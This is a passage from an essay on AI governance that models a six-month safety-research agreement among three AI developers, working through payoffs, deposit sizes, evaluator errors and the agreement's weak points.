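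These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so they are closer to real restraint than a published framework is. They resemble the safe choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, where playing safe in one round did not commit a player to doing so in the next. But those players were reacting to an opponent, while OpenAI was dealing with faults in its own systems, which it had reason to fix whatever its rivals did. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether it would slow down as part of an agreement.

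### A six-month agreement for three developers

Suppose three equally advanced developers want to do more than publish documents but don't trust one another enough to stop work. They could agree that each will spend a fixed amount of computing power on safety research every month for six months and share the results with the other two. Setting the amount in advance means nobody gains by starting low. The agreement would start only if all three sign, and an outside evaluator would check the computing records at the end of each month.

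Unlike a month of restraint, the research keeps its value even if the agreement collapses. It also slows each developer slightly, because it takes computing power away from building more capable models.

Suppose a month's research costs a developer 10 million euros and is worth 6 million to each of three developers. A developer that skips a month while the others do theirs also gains a lead worth 3 million.

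| What happens in a month | What one developer gains |
|---|---|
| All three do the research | 8 million euros |
| It skips while the other two do the research | 15 million euros |
| Nobody does the research | 0 |

A developer that skips a month gains 7 million euros. If the other two then stop, it loses 8 million in every remaining month, so it would lose money overall by skipping the first month. But no months remain after the sixth, so all three would skip that one. By backward induction, they would then have no reason to cooperate in the earlier months either.

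Each developer therefore pays a deposit at the start, and an outside body returns it after the sixth check. The deposit has to be more than 7 million euros to make month six worth completing. If the evaluator has a 50 percent chance of noticing a missed month, the deposit has to be more than 14 million. With checks every three months, a developer could skip three months and gain 21 million before anyone noticed, so even with a perfect evaluator, the deposit would have to be three times as large as with monthly checks.

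The agreement also has to specify what happens when a developer fails a check. That developer has 30 days to do the missing research, while the other two postpone their next step. If it still hasn't done the work by then, it loses its deposit and the agreement ends. The deposit goes to independent safety research, so the other two have no financial reason to invent a breach.

The agreement includes the 30 days because evaluators make mistakes. Three developers face 18 checks in total over six months. If each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing an honest developer, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30 percent. A false alarm should not end the agreement. In month six, a developer can challenge a mistake but gets no extra time for the research, because that would move the deadline.

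The agreement has a fixed review date at the end of month six, when it ends unless all three developers sign again and pay new deposits. This limit makes joining easier, since nobody commits to more than half a year, and it lets the developers change the monthly amount.

| Part of the agreement | Weak point |
|---|---|
| Monthly research | A developer can buy more computing power and carry on at full speed, or do research that is of little use |
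| Outside evaluator | A developer can hide work on computers that don't appear in its records |
| Response to a miss | Ending the agreement also ends the shared safety research, which harms people who had no part in the breach |
| Deposit | It deters cheating only if it is large compared with the value of a lead |
| Fixed review date | A developer can refuse to renew unless the others accept weaker terms |

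The deposit is the most fragile part, because the calculation assumes that a month's lead is worth only 3 million euros. If it were worth 500 million, a developer would gain 504 million by skipping a month. Deterring that with a 50 percent chance of detection would take a deposit of more than a billion euros from each developer. If a short lead could decide the whole race, the developers might not be able to afford a large enough deposit. A fourth developer that never signed would have no deposit to lose and could get ahead of all three.
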